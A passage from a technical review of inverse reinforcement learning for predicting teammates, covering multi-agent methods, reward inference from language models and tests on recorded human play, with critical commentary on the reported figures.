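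The learned rewards reproduced the recorded behaviour better than they matched the true rewards. Wu and colleagues measured the gap in behaviour by adding up the differences between the learned and recorded feature counts. For the Medic, the gap was 2.4 under the true reward, due to sampling noise alone, and 30.6 under the opposite reward. Under the learned rewards, it was 4.5 when the teammate's reward was known, 7.5 when the true profile was on the list and 4.5 when it was missing. The Explorer's gaps were between 1.3 and 3.1.

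Policies with similar totals can still choose different actions at each step, and those choices matter more to a robot that has to predict the next action. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true and learned action probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. The Explorer's was at most 0.04, against 0.32 for an agent with the opposite reward. The Medic's was between 0.10 and 0.13, still about half the 0.25 for an agent with the opposite reward. The comparison used the same 16 runs that the method had learned from. The study didn't test a rival algorithm or involve human participants.

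In another version, the method assumed that the teammate had the opposite of their true goals, and the weights never settled. An evacuation takes two teammates and an Explorer with reversed goals evacuates nobody, so no reward for the Medic could reproduce the evacuations in the recordings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends heavily on its list of profiles, and suggest adding each newly learned reward to the list and running the method again.

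### When teammates see different things

In the equilibrium formula above, every agent chooses its action based on the full state $s$, including things that only a colleague can see. *Dec-AIRL* (Suresh, Gui and Doshi, 2023) gives the example of two people sorting onions on opposite sides of a conveyor belt. Each picks up an onion, inspects it, and either bins it or puts it back on the belt. A colleague's next move depends on whether the onion they are holding is blemished, but the blemish may face away from everyone else.

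Dec-AIRL divides the full state into a local state for each agent, and each agent's policy depends only on its own local state. During training, a central critic uses both agents' local states to estimate how well the team is doing, while each policy learns from its own agent's local state. Adversarial IRL supplies a single reward for the whole team, so the method infers the team's goal rather than each member's.

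The reward depends on actions as well as states. Suresh and colleagues avoid the state-only reward of the original adversarial IRL because it requires strong assumptions. But a reward that depends on actions can be tied to the task's old layout, as in the earlier example of an agent rewarded for turning right. Suresh and colleagues do not test whether their reward transfers.

Suresh and colleagues first tested Dec-AIRL in a simulation where a robot arm feeds a patient who leans towards the spoon. Trained reinforcement-learning policies supplied about 100,000 recorded steps of demonstrations. The researchers compared Dec-AIRL with the multi-agent adversarial IRL of Yu and colleagues (MA-AIRL) and with Co-GAIL, which imitates human–robot teams without inferring a reward. Both comparison methods learn policies that need the full state, including the patient's joint angles. To simulate an imperfect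 camera, the researchers shifted the patient's state by a small offset when they ran the learned policies. An adverse interaction here is any contact between the robot and the patient other than at the mouth.

| Average over 100 episodes | Steps to finish | Adverse interactions | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 24.5 | 4 | 148.6 |
| Dec-AIRL | 35 | 7 | 143.2 |
| MA-AIRL | 131.2 | 12 | 108 |
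| Co-GAIL | 164.5 | 19 | 91.4 |

The offset is realistic, but it affects the competing methods most, because they rely on the patient's state and Dec-AIRL's robot does not. Suresh and colleagues report no results without the offset, so it's unclear how much of the difference between the methods comes from better learning.

For the onion task, Suresh and colleagues recorded four pairs of people sorting ten batches of ten onions each, which gave about 25,000 joint state-action pairs. Each person's local state had 96 possible values, covering where the onion and the hand were, whether the onion looked good, and whether both people were reaching for the belt at once. Dec-AIRL matched more of the recorded actions than MA-AIRL or Co-GAIL did, but the researchers mention no separate test recordings. Its policy also led to fewer clashes on the belt: 27 over 2,304 states, compared with 96 for MA-AIRL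 and 153 for Co-GAIL. In a typical clash, the MA-AIRL robot classified the person's onion as blemished, predicted that it would go in the bin, and put its own onion down just as the person put theirs back.

Dec-AIRL doesn't make that forecast. It learns a policy for the human side of the belt, but that policy takes the person's local state as input, and the robot can't see all of that state. The robot instead works from what it can observe, such as the position of the person's gloved hand. This avoids collisions, but the result provides little evidence of how well a robot could predict the person's next action.

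Suresh and colleagues ran five sessions of ten onions each with a physical robot arm and members of their laboratory, who sorted in a fixed way. On average, the human-robot team left one blemished onion on the belt per session with Dec-AIRL and two with MA-AIRL, while two people left none. With either method, the team threw away two good onions per session. The robot's ability to spot blemishes affects these figures as much as its teamwork does.

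### Teams whose members come and go

In the table example, the robot may need a person only for the screws. *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suresh, Jain and colleagues, 2024) extends Dec-AIRL to teams whose members can join or leave during the task. The extended version, oDec-AIRL, adds a label for who is currently in the team. The reward depends on this label, and each agent's policy depends on both the label and the agent's own local state. oDec-AIRL also models the probability that an action changes the team, for example when the robot calls for help.

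The first simulation had firefighters on a three-by-three grid with a large, a medium and a small fire. The second was a table assembly in which the robot could position parts by itself but needed a person to do the screwing. Both tasks imposed a penalty for every step that an extra agent was present. The demonstrations were also simulated, and the experimenters designed them to reflect human preferences.

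With three firefighters, oDec-AIRL earned an average reward of 37.9 per episode and Dec-AIRL earned 35.7. In the table task, the rewards were 4.1 and 1.7. oDec-AIRL kept the person for 13.2 of 19.6 steps, while Dec-AIRL finished in 16.3 steps but kept the person throughout. oDec-AIRL's higher reward is partly built in, because Dec-AIRL can't represent an absent teammate and so is penalized for always having one. Neither task tested how accurately the robot predicted its teammate's actions.

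In a pilot study with a physical robot arm, six people assembled the table twice each. All the trials succeeded, and people were not needed for about 18% of the assembly time. But the experimenters encouraged participants to follow the policy that oDec-AIRL had learned for the human, so the study tested whether a robot can carry out its half of the plan and call for help at a sensible moment, not whether people left to themselves behave as the learned policy predicts. *Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Suresh, 2024) adds a version that learns a separate reward for each type of human partner and allows a partner's type to change.

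### Averaging over what the others will do

Multi-agent inverse Q-learning goes back to the equilibrium assumption but makes it easier to compute. In the equilibrium formula, Ana's policy depends on Ben's and Ben's on Ana's, so a method has to solve for both together. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid this by learning the average directly. Their method, MAMQL, estimates for each agent

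$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = E_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\right]$$

$\bar Q_i$ is the value of an action averaged over what the teammates are likely to do. Putting it into the ordinary Boltzmann formula gives the agent's policy. As long as the teammates' policies stay fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, so MAMQL can use the single-agent method IQ-Learn.

IQ-Learn works backwards from values to rewards by subtracting the discounted value of what follows an action:

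$$\bar R_i(s,a_i) = \bar Q_i(s,a_i) - \gamma E\left[V_i(s')\right]$$

Training adjusts $\bar Q_i$ to raise this implied reward for the demonstrators' actions and lower it for the current policies' actions. It doesn't need a classifier. Training uses the full state and everyone's recorded actions. Afterwards, each agent chooses its action from the full state, without access to the actions the others are about to take.

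The result is an average reward, and the final step is to estimate a full reward $R_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})$ with that average. In a state where two agents have five actions each, there are 25 joint actions but only five averages to constrain agent $i$'s rewards. At an intersection with four cars and three actions each, there are 81 joint actions and three averages. Many full rewards fit the same averages, so a regularisation term is needed to select one.

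This still allows the mistake that the single-agent robot made about Ana. When she works with Ben, her average reward is 2.79 for holding and 0.21 for driving the screw. A reward of 3 for splitting the jobs would produce these averages, but so would a reward of 2.79 for holding and 0.21 for driving the screw, whatever Ben does. Only the first reward predicts that she will switch jobs when Carla arrives.

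Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulations. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour and can earn six times as much from purple gems, but only if both stand on purple gems at once. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup in a cramped kitchen. In the third, four cars negotiate an intersection. The demonstrators were all trained reinforcement-learning agents, and no people or physical robots took part. The table compares average returns and shows both agents' returns for Gems.

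| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 / 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 / 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with everyone's actions | 11.45 / 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn for each agent separately | 8.65 / 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 / 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 / 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the demonstrators in two of the tasks and earned a little over half their reward in Overcooked. Treating each agent separately worked poorly wherever success depended on coordination. The comparison with behaviour cloning is uneven because cloning used only the recordings, while MAMQL also practised in the simulator for 4,000 to 13,000 episodes.

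Haynam and colleagues also report that MAMQL's actions were 20 to 66 times closer to the demonstrators' than those of competing methods, and that its squared reward error was 3 to 300 times smaller. These ratios are encouraging, but they don't measure how often MAMQL would predict the next action correctly. The reward comparison is also odd in Gems, because the experimenters trained the demonstrators with an extra reward for approaching purple gems, so the reward that shaped their behaviour was not quite the game's reward.

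It's still useful to inspect the inferred reward directly, because a policy's score doesn't show what is wrong with it. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a task in which a swarm of simulated agents has to meet up. In a randomly chosen state, one agent was to the right of the swarm, and the reward inferred by MA-AIRL favoured accelerating further right, away from the others. A version that used the task's symmetry favoured accelerating left. This is only one agent in one state, but an experimenter watching real people would have had no true reward to compare with the inferred one to spot the error.

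### When the partner does not follow the model

Simulated agents often follow the model that the method assumes, which makes their goals easier to infer than people's. The clearest case is Wu and colleagues' last test, in which the demonstrators started out unsure of each other's goals and used Bayes' rule to update their beliefs over a list of profiles, as MIRL-ToM assumes. The same software planned the actions of the demonstrators and the learned agents. The feature-count gaps were small, at about 2.6 for each agent, but this mainly confirms that the method works when its assumptions are true.

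Haynam and colleagues gave MAMQL a slightly harder test by using demonstrators trained with standard methods, which do not enforce the equilibrium formula. The results suggest that MAMQL tolerates some deviation from the formula. Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases that no policy of this kind can capture.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison of simulated and human partners, because they ran the same method on both in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. Unlike IRL, the method takes the shared goal and the reward as given and infers what the partner can do, such as picking up plates or entering the kitchen. It samples 500 possible sets of capabilities, plans how a team with each set would do the task, and keeps the sets whose plans resemble what happened. It infers that the partner has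 a capability if more than half of the remaining sets include it.

In a simulated household, the partner planned with the same model and the plans had a clear order of preference. After five tasks, the method had identified the partner's 20 capabilities almost perfectly. The share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% for a capable partner and below 5% for a less capable one.

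Tisnikar and colleagues then used a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities, in which many plans work equally well. The simulated partners still followed the planner, and the method got about two of the ten capabilities wrong. But for two of the three types of partner, the share of corrected actions hardly changed as the estimates improved. The robot had learned to avoid giving its partner impossible jobs, but it couldn't tell which of the possible jobs the partner would choose.

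Finally, 15 people played the same game. The experimenters blocked certain actions, so they knew each player's true capabilities but not how the player would use them. Comparing the 225 recorded episodes with a single plan for each set of capabilities worked badly, because people rarely did what the planner would have done. A second version of the method compares each recording with up to 50 varied plans for each set of capabilities, and keeps the set if any plan is close to the recording.

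| Share of capabilities judged wrongly | Simulated partner, single plan | People, single plan | People, varied plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner can't handle vegetables | about 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Partner can't cut or deliver | about 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Partner can't handle plates or deliver | about 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Replacing the planner with people more than doubled the error for every type of partner, although the people also played with an assistant that never adapted to them, which makes the two tests different. The varied plans removed much of this increase, but the remaining errors are large. The first and third types lack three of the ten listed capabilities, so a robot that assumed its partner could do everything would have an error of 0.30 for both. The improved method's errors with people were only slightly lower, at 0.29 and 0.27.

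## Trained AI systems as the observed partner

A trained AI system is like a person in that nobody wrote down how it chooses its actions. But experimenters often know which reward they trained it on, which makes it more like a simulated planner.

### How an AI partner differs from a person

If the robot's partner at the bench is another robot arm controlled by a language model, an experimenter can put that arm in the same state a thousand times and estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often it reaches for a leg. A person would remember the earlier trials and get bored. The experimenter can also swap the bins and run the arm again, which can distinguish between rewards that fit the old recordings equally well.

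A robot that can run a copy of its partner can predict the partner's next action without IRL, by observing what the copy does. An inferred reward is more useful when the partner belongs to somebody else, or when the robot also has to infer its partner's goal.

Experimenters can compare an inferred reward with the training reward, but the training reward may not describe what the arm learned to do. If the legs were always on the left during training, the arm may have learned to reach left.

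The arm's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the text instructions it is given. Suppose it reaches for a leg 88% of the time when the prompt asks for a fast assembly and 27% of the time when the prompt asks for a tidy bench. A robot that fits one reward function to equal numbers of recordings from both prompts will predict 57.5%, which is wrong under either prompt. The robot could avoid this error by treating the prompt as part of the state, but the arm's owner may keep the prompt secret.

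An agent can behave differently from run to run, even with the same task and starting point. *Divergent Paths* (2026) follows 100 runs of a tool-using agent on one retail task from the Tau2-Bench benchmark and tests whether successful and failed runs look different. It focuses on how a run ends and does not predict the agent's next action.

### Teaming with an agent whose reward is hidden

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*, train AI teammates to support agents whose reward they never see. Before the teammates meet their partner, the method, STUN, draws many reward functions at random, trains a surrogate partner on each one, and records their behavior. It also trains the teammates alongside these surrogates. The teammates receive the parameters of the surrogate's reward as an extra input, so they learn a single policy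 that covers many possible goals. With a new partner, STUN only has to estimate the reward parameters and feed them into this policy.

It estimates them by kernel-density Bayesian inverse learning, which avoids planning afresh for every candidate reward. For each candidate, it looks up what surrogates with similar rewards did in similar situations:

$$\hat p(o,a \mid R) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{m} K\big((o,a),(o_j,a_j)\big)\,\frac{K_R(R,R_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} K_R(R,R_l)}$$

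Here $o$ is what the partner observes, $a$ is its action, and $(o_j,a_j,R_j)$ is one of the $m$ surrogate records. The kernel $K$ measures the similarity between two records, and $K_R$ measures the similarity between two rewards. Both shrink with distance. Suppose surrogates with rewards near A and near B were in the present situation equally often, and 80% of the first group and 30% of the second reached for a leg. If the partner reaches for a leg, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Repeating this update for every recorded action gives a posterior over rewards.

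Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for teammates that learn from the inferred reward by Q-learning, a standard method that repeatedly corrects its estimates of action values. In a finite decision process, the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the corrections shrink at a suitable rate ($\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$) and the inferred reward is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Choosing the most probable reward doesn't guarantee that it is unbiased. For example, if a reward is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, the most probable value is 0 but the average is 4.

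The proof that the inferred reward is unbiased looks incomplete to me. It relies on a lemma that assumes the prior gives some probability to rewards arbitrarily close to the true one. With unlimited surrogate records and observations of the partner, the posterior concentrates on rewards that predict the partner's behaviour correctly. But many rewards can predict the same behaviour, and an estimate that is correct in the limit can still be biased after a finite number of observations. Also, the theorem covers Q-learning, whereas the teammates in the experiments used policies trained in advance.

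The main tests used six maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in a strategy game. Zhang and colleagues replaced the challenge's usual reward for winning with two others, one for the health of surviving friendly units and one for damage to the enemy. Partners ranged from cautious to aggressive depending on how they weighted the two rewards. On one map, they paired STUN with 11 kinds of partner, including several trained with standard algorithms.

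STUN's average reward on that map was 2.31, compared with 2.07 for teammates that always played aggressively and 1.80 for the best teammates trained on a random mixture of goals. STUN outperformed the other teammates with 9 of the 11 partners, and its advantage reached 50% on some of the hardest maps. In a separate predator-and-prey simulation, the partners changed their goals every 20 epochs and STUN adapted within 5 to 10. Its performance in that simulation fell considerably when it used fixed reward parameters instead of inferred ones. Knowing the partner's goal therefore seems to help, but none of the competing teammates inferred a reward, so the tests don't show whether another IRL method would have done as well.

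In experiments without human participants, Zhang and colleagues measured team return but did not report how often the inferred reward predicted the partner's next action. They also compared the inferred reward parameters with the true ones on the StarCraft maps, and the two matched well. The inference was fairly easy because STUN was given the two possible components of the reward and only had to estimate their balance.

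### What a language model was trained to prefer

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model approximates people's judgements and scores the language model's replies. In two related studies, researchers trained language models this way and then tried to recover the reward from the models' text. In the main experiments, the reward came from a classifier that penalised toxic language, so the researchers already knew the reward they were trying to recover.

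*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The method treats non-toxic outputs of the trained model as demonstrations and toxic outputs of the earlier model as behaviour to avoid. It then fits a reward that scores the non-toxic outputs higher by a clear margin, with a heavier penalty when a toxic output scores above a non-toxic one. The reward is a linear function of the language model's internal representation of the text.

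The researchers took 2,000 sentences from Jigsaw, a public collection of comments labelled for toxicity, and held back 500 for testing, half of them toxic. The inferred reward classified 84.15% of the test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. When the RLHF training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

These figures don't show that the method found the reward used in training. Joselowitz and colleagues report that the inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the original reward did, so a copy of the original would have scored lower. They also found eight rewards for the smaller model that classified about equally well but differed in how strongly they penalised toxic sentences or favoured harmless ones.

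Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a posterior over rewards instead of a single reward. They treat each reply as a single action. For each prompt, they take one reply $o^+$ from the RLHF-trained model and one reply $o^-$ from the model before training, and assume that

$$P(o^+ \text{ preferred to } o^-) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\left[R(o^+) - R(o^-)\right]\right)}$$

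This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two actions, with $\alpha$ as the rationality parameter. The main score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the inferred reward is higher for the trained model's reply, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Pairwise accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| Helpfulness | 0.725 | 0.729 |

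The toxicity test used replies of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) to prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection. The helpfulness test used prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a different reward model.

Bou and colleagues describe the inferred probabilities as well calibrated, but I would be cautious about that. For the smaller model on toxicity, they report an accuracy of 0.752 and a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.053. A wrongly ranked pair has a squared error of at least 0.25, so that accuracy implies a Brier score of at least 0.062. The two figures can't describe the same probabilities. The researchers rescaled some probabilities before scoring them, which may explain the difference.

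A more useful result came from adding irrelevant keywords to prompts. Uncertainty about the reward separated the resulting replies from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's score reached only 0.55 to 0.58. A robot could use this uncertainty as a warning that its partner has received an unusual prompt.

Bou and colleagues also used the inferred reward to train the original model. With the reward inferred from the first of five batches of data, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training with rewards inferred after later batches produced fluent text with about as little toxicity as training with the true reward did.

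Joselowitz and colleagues predict whether people would label a sentence as toxic, and Bou and colleagues predict which of two finished replies came from the trained model. Neither study predicts what a language model will do next. The model in Bou and colleagues' study generated its reply from an enormous number of possible ones, not from a pair, so a reward that ranks 77% of pairs correctly could still give almost no probability to the reply that the model writes.

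### Predicting an agent's next move

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a setting closer to the robot's problem in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, play a game on a nine-by-nine grid described in text. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal by moving left, right, up or down. It saw the whole grid at every step but not its earlier moves, so those moves could affect its choices only through the current state.

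The researchers recorded 200 games with 3,194 decisions and fitted a simple form of IRL. This form assigns a value to each state and applies the Boltzmann formula to the values of the states that the four moves lead to. Each state's value is a weighted sum of features taken from the model's internal activations, so the method needs access to the partner's internals.

On held-out data, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of moves correctly using activations from before the model had reasoned about its move, and 45.2% using activations from the end of its reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. The same method recovered much more structure from a perfect planner's moves, so the agent's behaviour probably explains at least part of the poor result. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examine, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it, a move that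 no sensible reward for reaching the goal explains.

Reading the agent's reasoning worked much better. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. The model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. A robot that could interrupt a copy of its partner like this would often know the next move well before the partner made it. However, it would need the reasoning from that same decision, because the agent samples its words at random and a fresh run could reason differently.

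The same technique produced the best evidence that an agent's choice depends on more than the state. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's forced choice tended to follow the transplanted text. A reward that depends only on the agent's position, the key and the door can't represent this influence.

All the games used the same grid, so the experiment doesn't test whether the inferred values transfer to other grids. Moving a wall could make the values wrong, because they already include the route to the goal.

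Other recent work uses IRL to train language models. *rePIRL* (2026) learns rewards for the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning from expert examples. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes an experiment on artificial arithmetic problems, in which a model must call tools such as "add" and "divide" in the right order. Neither result shows how well an observer could predict an agent that is already in use. No published test appears to infer a reward from a deployed tool-using agent's record and measure how often that reward correctly predicts the next tool call.

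### Inferring a program instead of a reward

The closest substitute for such a test uses programs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows a routine, so an observer can often predict it without working out what the person wants. For example, a few lines of code can describe the routine of a partner who always fits the legs clockwise and then fetches the shelf.

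The ROTE method prompts a language model with the partner's recent actions to write 30 short Python programs that could have produced them. It then weights the programs using Bayes' rule. Each program outputs one action for each situation. ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\epsilon$ and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the others. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each mistake multiplies it by 0.02. If two programs start with equal weight, one that predicts 19 of 20 actions correctly ends up with about four million times the weight of one that predicts 15 correctly. ROTE predicts the action whose programs have the largest total weight.

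Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with three baselines: behaviour cloning, a language model prompted directly for the next action, and AutoToM, which infers beliefs and goals and then plans from them. One kind of test took place in a grid world with coloured blocks and six actions, where scripted agents followed ten routines that the researchers had written, and ten people acted out their own interpretations of the same routines. The other took place in Partnr, a household simulator, where the methods had to predict which of 19 tools an agent controlled by a language model would use next.

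The table gives each method's accuracy with the best of three language models. For ROTE, the figure is also the best of four versions. The last column gives the accuracy of random guessing.

| Observed agent | Predicted | ROTE | Prompted model | AutoToM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | Next ten moves | 0.522 | 0.340 | 0.202 | 0.167 |
| People | Next ten moves | 0.329 | 0.176 | 0.156 | 0.167 |
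| Household agents | Next tool | 0.537 | 0.333 | 0.050 | 0.053 |

ROTE also did significantly better than behaviour cloning in all three settings. When a scripted agent moved to a new grid, the programs inferred in the old grid still predicted its moves better than the baselines did, though less well than before. But a program tied to the old layout can fail in a new one, just as a reward can.

The household result is the closest available evidence on tool-using agents, but the test covered only one decision near the end of each episode. ROTE also had to predict only the tool, so "pick up" counted as correct whichever object the agent picked up. A robot that has to stay out of its partner's way would need to predict the object too.

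Jha and colleagues did not test IRL. The most similar baseline, AutoToM, scored exactly zero on every task with two of the three language models, which suggests that it often failed to produce a usable answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether programs would predict better than a well-fitted reward function.

The result for people probably overstates how well ROTE predicts human behavior, because the participants were acting out routines that the researchers had designed as programs. Another 25 people tried to predict the participants' moves after watching three extra examples of each participant's play, and ROTE was about as accurate overall. ROTE did better on repetitive movements, such as going up until blocked and then down, while the human observers did better when the player was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks into a corner.

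## Tests on recorded human behaviour

Jha and colleagues predicted the moves of ten people who were acting out routines the researchers had written. People pursuing their own aims are a harder test. Nobody knows their true reward functions, or even whether they have any, so researchers can only check how well an inferred reward predicts what people did.

### New episodes, new people and new tasks

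Researchers fit a method to some of the recordings and score its predictions on the rest, because a method can fit recordings closely by memorising them without being able to predict what a person will do next. Kim and colleagues compared several methods on people's play in two simulated road tasks, and scored them on both the training and the held-out recordings. In one training run on the street-crossing task, behaviour cloning predicted 76.5% of the training actions but only 68.8% of the held-out ones. Standard adversarial IRL (AIRL) predicted 57.0% and 54.4%, respectively.

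Kim and colleagues held out whole episodes of the highway task for testing, rather than steps chosen at random. The task logged an action every fifth of a second, and a driver who is cruising at one step is usually still cruising at the next. With a random split, most test steps would therefore have had near-copies in the training data.

Suppose a robot has watched Ana build fifty tables. Predicting how she will build the next one tests it on a new episode, predicting how Ben will build his first table tests it on a new person, and predicting how Ana will build a bookcase tests it on a new task. A predictor can do well on the first test and badly on the other two. For example, knowing that Ana starts with the left-hand leg helps predict how she will build her next table, but not how she will build a bookcase without legs or how Ben will build his table.

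### Crossing a road and overtaking on a highway

The two road tasks tested new episodes only. In the first, 52 people used the keyboard to guide a figure across several roads within 30 seconds. They scored points for progress and for finishing early, and lost points if a car hit the figure. In the second, 47 people drove along a three-lane road. Their score grew with the square of their speed, and the drive ended when they crashed, ran out of fuel or had overtaken every other car.

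Kim and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. They had 5,803 crossing episodes (85 to 146 per person) and 4,089 drives (44 to 168 per person). For testing, they held out every episode on 8 of the 40 street maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios shared by all participants.

They compared standard AIRL and cloning with a new version of AIRL that lets people's foresight vary with the situation. The table also includes two simpler versions of the new method, one that always looks the same number of steps ahead and one that sets its foresight once at the start of each episode. The first row is for a predictor that ignores the situation, always names the most common action, and uses each action's overall frequency as its probability. Its results are calculated from the action frequencies that Kim and colleagues report.

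| Predictor | Crossing: top-1 | Crossing: NLL | Highway: top-1 | Highway: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies | 0.414 | at most 1.27 | 0.794 | 0.77 |
| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | 15.67 | 0.629 | 4.422 |
| AIRL, fixed foresight | 0.610 | 2.109 | 0.654 | 2.681 |
| AIRL, foresight set per episode | 0.617 | 1.656 | 0.675 | 1.742 |
| AIRL, state-dependent foresight | 0.647 | 1.579 | 0.718 | 1.505 |
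| Time-to-collision rule | 0.485 | 1.170 | 0.794 | 0.674 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.689 | 0.948 | 0.794 | 0.617 |

State-dependent foresight predicts people better than standard AIRL does on both tasks, and cloning predicts them better still. But the IRL results look much weaker when compared with the first row. On the highway, people did nothing at 79.4% of the held-out steps, so always predicting "nothing" gives a top-1 accuracy of 0.794. Cloning and the time-to-collision rule also score 0.794, and the foresight model scores lower.

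On the highway, cloning's negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.617 is better than the 0.77 of the overall frequencies, so its probabilities must vary usefully with the situation, even though its first guess is nearly always "nothing". The foresight model's NLL is worse than that of the overall frequencies on both tasks. On the highway, it gave "accelerate" an average probability of 15.7%, whereas people accelerated at 9.1% of steps.

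Top-1 accuracy is a poor measure for tasks like this one, in which people mostly do nothing. Lane changes made up about 6% of the held-out steps, but they are what another driver most needs to predict. A predictor that always outputs "nothing" misses all of them.

Standard AIRL's poor scores probably come from adversarial training and not from inferring a reward. Kim and colleagues also tested GAIL, an adversarial method that imitates people without learning a reward, and it scored about as badly, with an NLL of 14.22 on the crossing and 5.761 on the highway. They did not test a method like the maximum-entropy one that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi routes, which fits its reward by maximising the likelihood of the recordings and so should be better suited to this measure. The results therefore don't show that cloning beats IRL in general.

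### How the foresight model works

Standard AIRL assumes that people consider all future rewards. Kim and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that time pressure and the risk of large losses can shorten that distance. Their model therefore combines several policies that look different distances ahead.

Training has two stages. In the first, adversarial IRL learns a single reward and four policies that all optimise it. Each policy explicitly sums rewards over a different number of steps, its depth $h$, and has a learned critic that estimates the value of everything after that. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps on the crossing, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) on the highway.

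The second stage freezes the reward and the policies and trains a router, a small network that gives each depth a weight $p(h \mid s)$ in each state. The model's prediction is the weighted average

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the two-step policy walks forward with probability 0.7 and the ten-step policy with probability 0.2. If the router gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and gives the other depths zero weight, the model predicts a step forward with probability 0.50. Training adjusts the router's weights to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, so this stage resembles behaviour cloning.

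Most of the improvement in NLL comes from combining several policies, and only a little from matching foresight to the situation. Averaged over two training runs on the highway, a single 12-step policy had an NLL of 2.68. Mixing the four policies equally, without a router, lowered it to 1.56, and the router lowered it to 1.47. A mixture helps because it gives an action a tiny probability only if all its policies do. If one policy gives an action a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.2, their penalties average 5.4, but an equal mixture has a penalty of 2.3. The router does more for top-1 accuracy, which it raised from 0.688 to 0.720 in one of the runs.

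A policy's depth also measures foresight less precisely than the term suggests. Kim and colleagues point out that if the critics were exactly right, every depth would give the same training signal on average, because the critic would account for whatever the explicit sum left out. The depths produce different behaviour only because the critics learn from limited experience.

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred depths with questionnaires to check whether they reflect anything real about people. On the crossing task, the depths of more anxious people varied less from state to state (rank correlation −0.295, p = 0.033), but after adjusting for people's game scores the correlation was −0.225 and no longer significant. More impulsive people shifted towards greater depth near another car on the highway (0.423, p = 0.003, after the same adjustment), but the size of a person's shift reproduced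 poorly across training runs. The inferred depths may therefore carry some information about people, but they are not yet a reliable measure of how far ahead a particular person looks.

### Playing the whole episode

When the policies played whole episodes themselves, standard AIRL matched people's results on the highway slightly better than cloning did, and the foresight model did better still. The foresight model's rate of overtaking every car differed from people's by 0.119 on average, compared with 0.141 for cloning. On the crossing task, its success rate differed from people's by 0.178, compared with 0.190 for cloning.

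The foresight model has the smallest gap on both tasks, but its lead over cloning on the crossing is too small to mean much. Each person had only eight held-out episodes, so the success rate the models are supposed to match is itself a rough estimate. Kim and colleagues calculate that even a model with exactly the right success rate for every person would have an average gap of 0.122, and they do not treat differences on this measure as evidence that the models differ.

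Highway crashes separate the methods more clearly. People crashed in 72.9% of the held-out drives, so a policy that crashed every time would have a gap of 0.271. Cloning's gap was 0.257, compared with 0.170 for the foresight model and 0.163 for standard AIRL. The cloned drivers therefore probably crashed on nearly every drive, even though cloning gave the best next-action probabilities of any method in the study. Small mistakes may have led them into situations that the recordings never covered.

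IRL's advantage here comes partly from things other than inferring intent. The IRL policies practised in the simulator, so they could learn to recover from their own mistakes. The researchers also supplied part of the goal that IRL is supposed to infer, by adding to the learned reward a fixed penalty for collisions and, on the crossing task, a bonus for getting across quickly.

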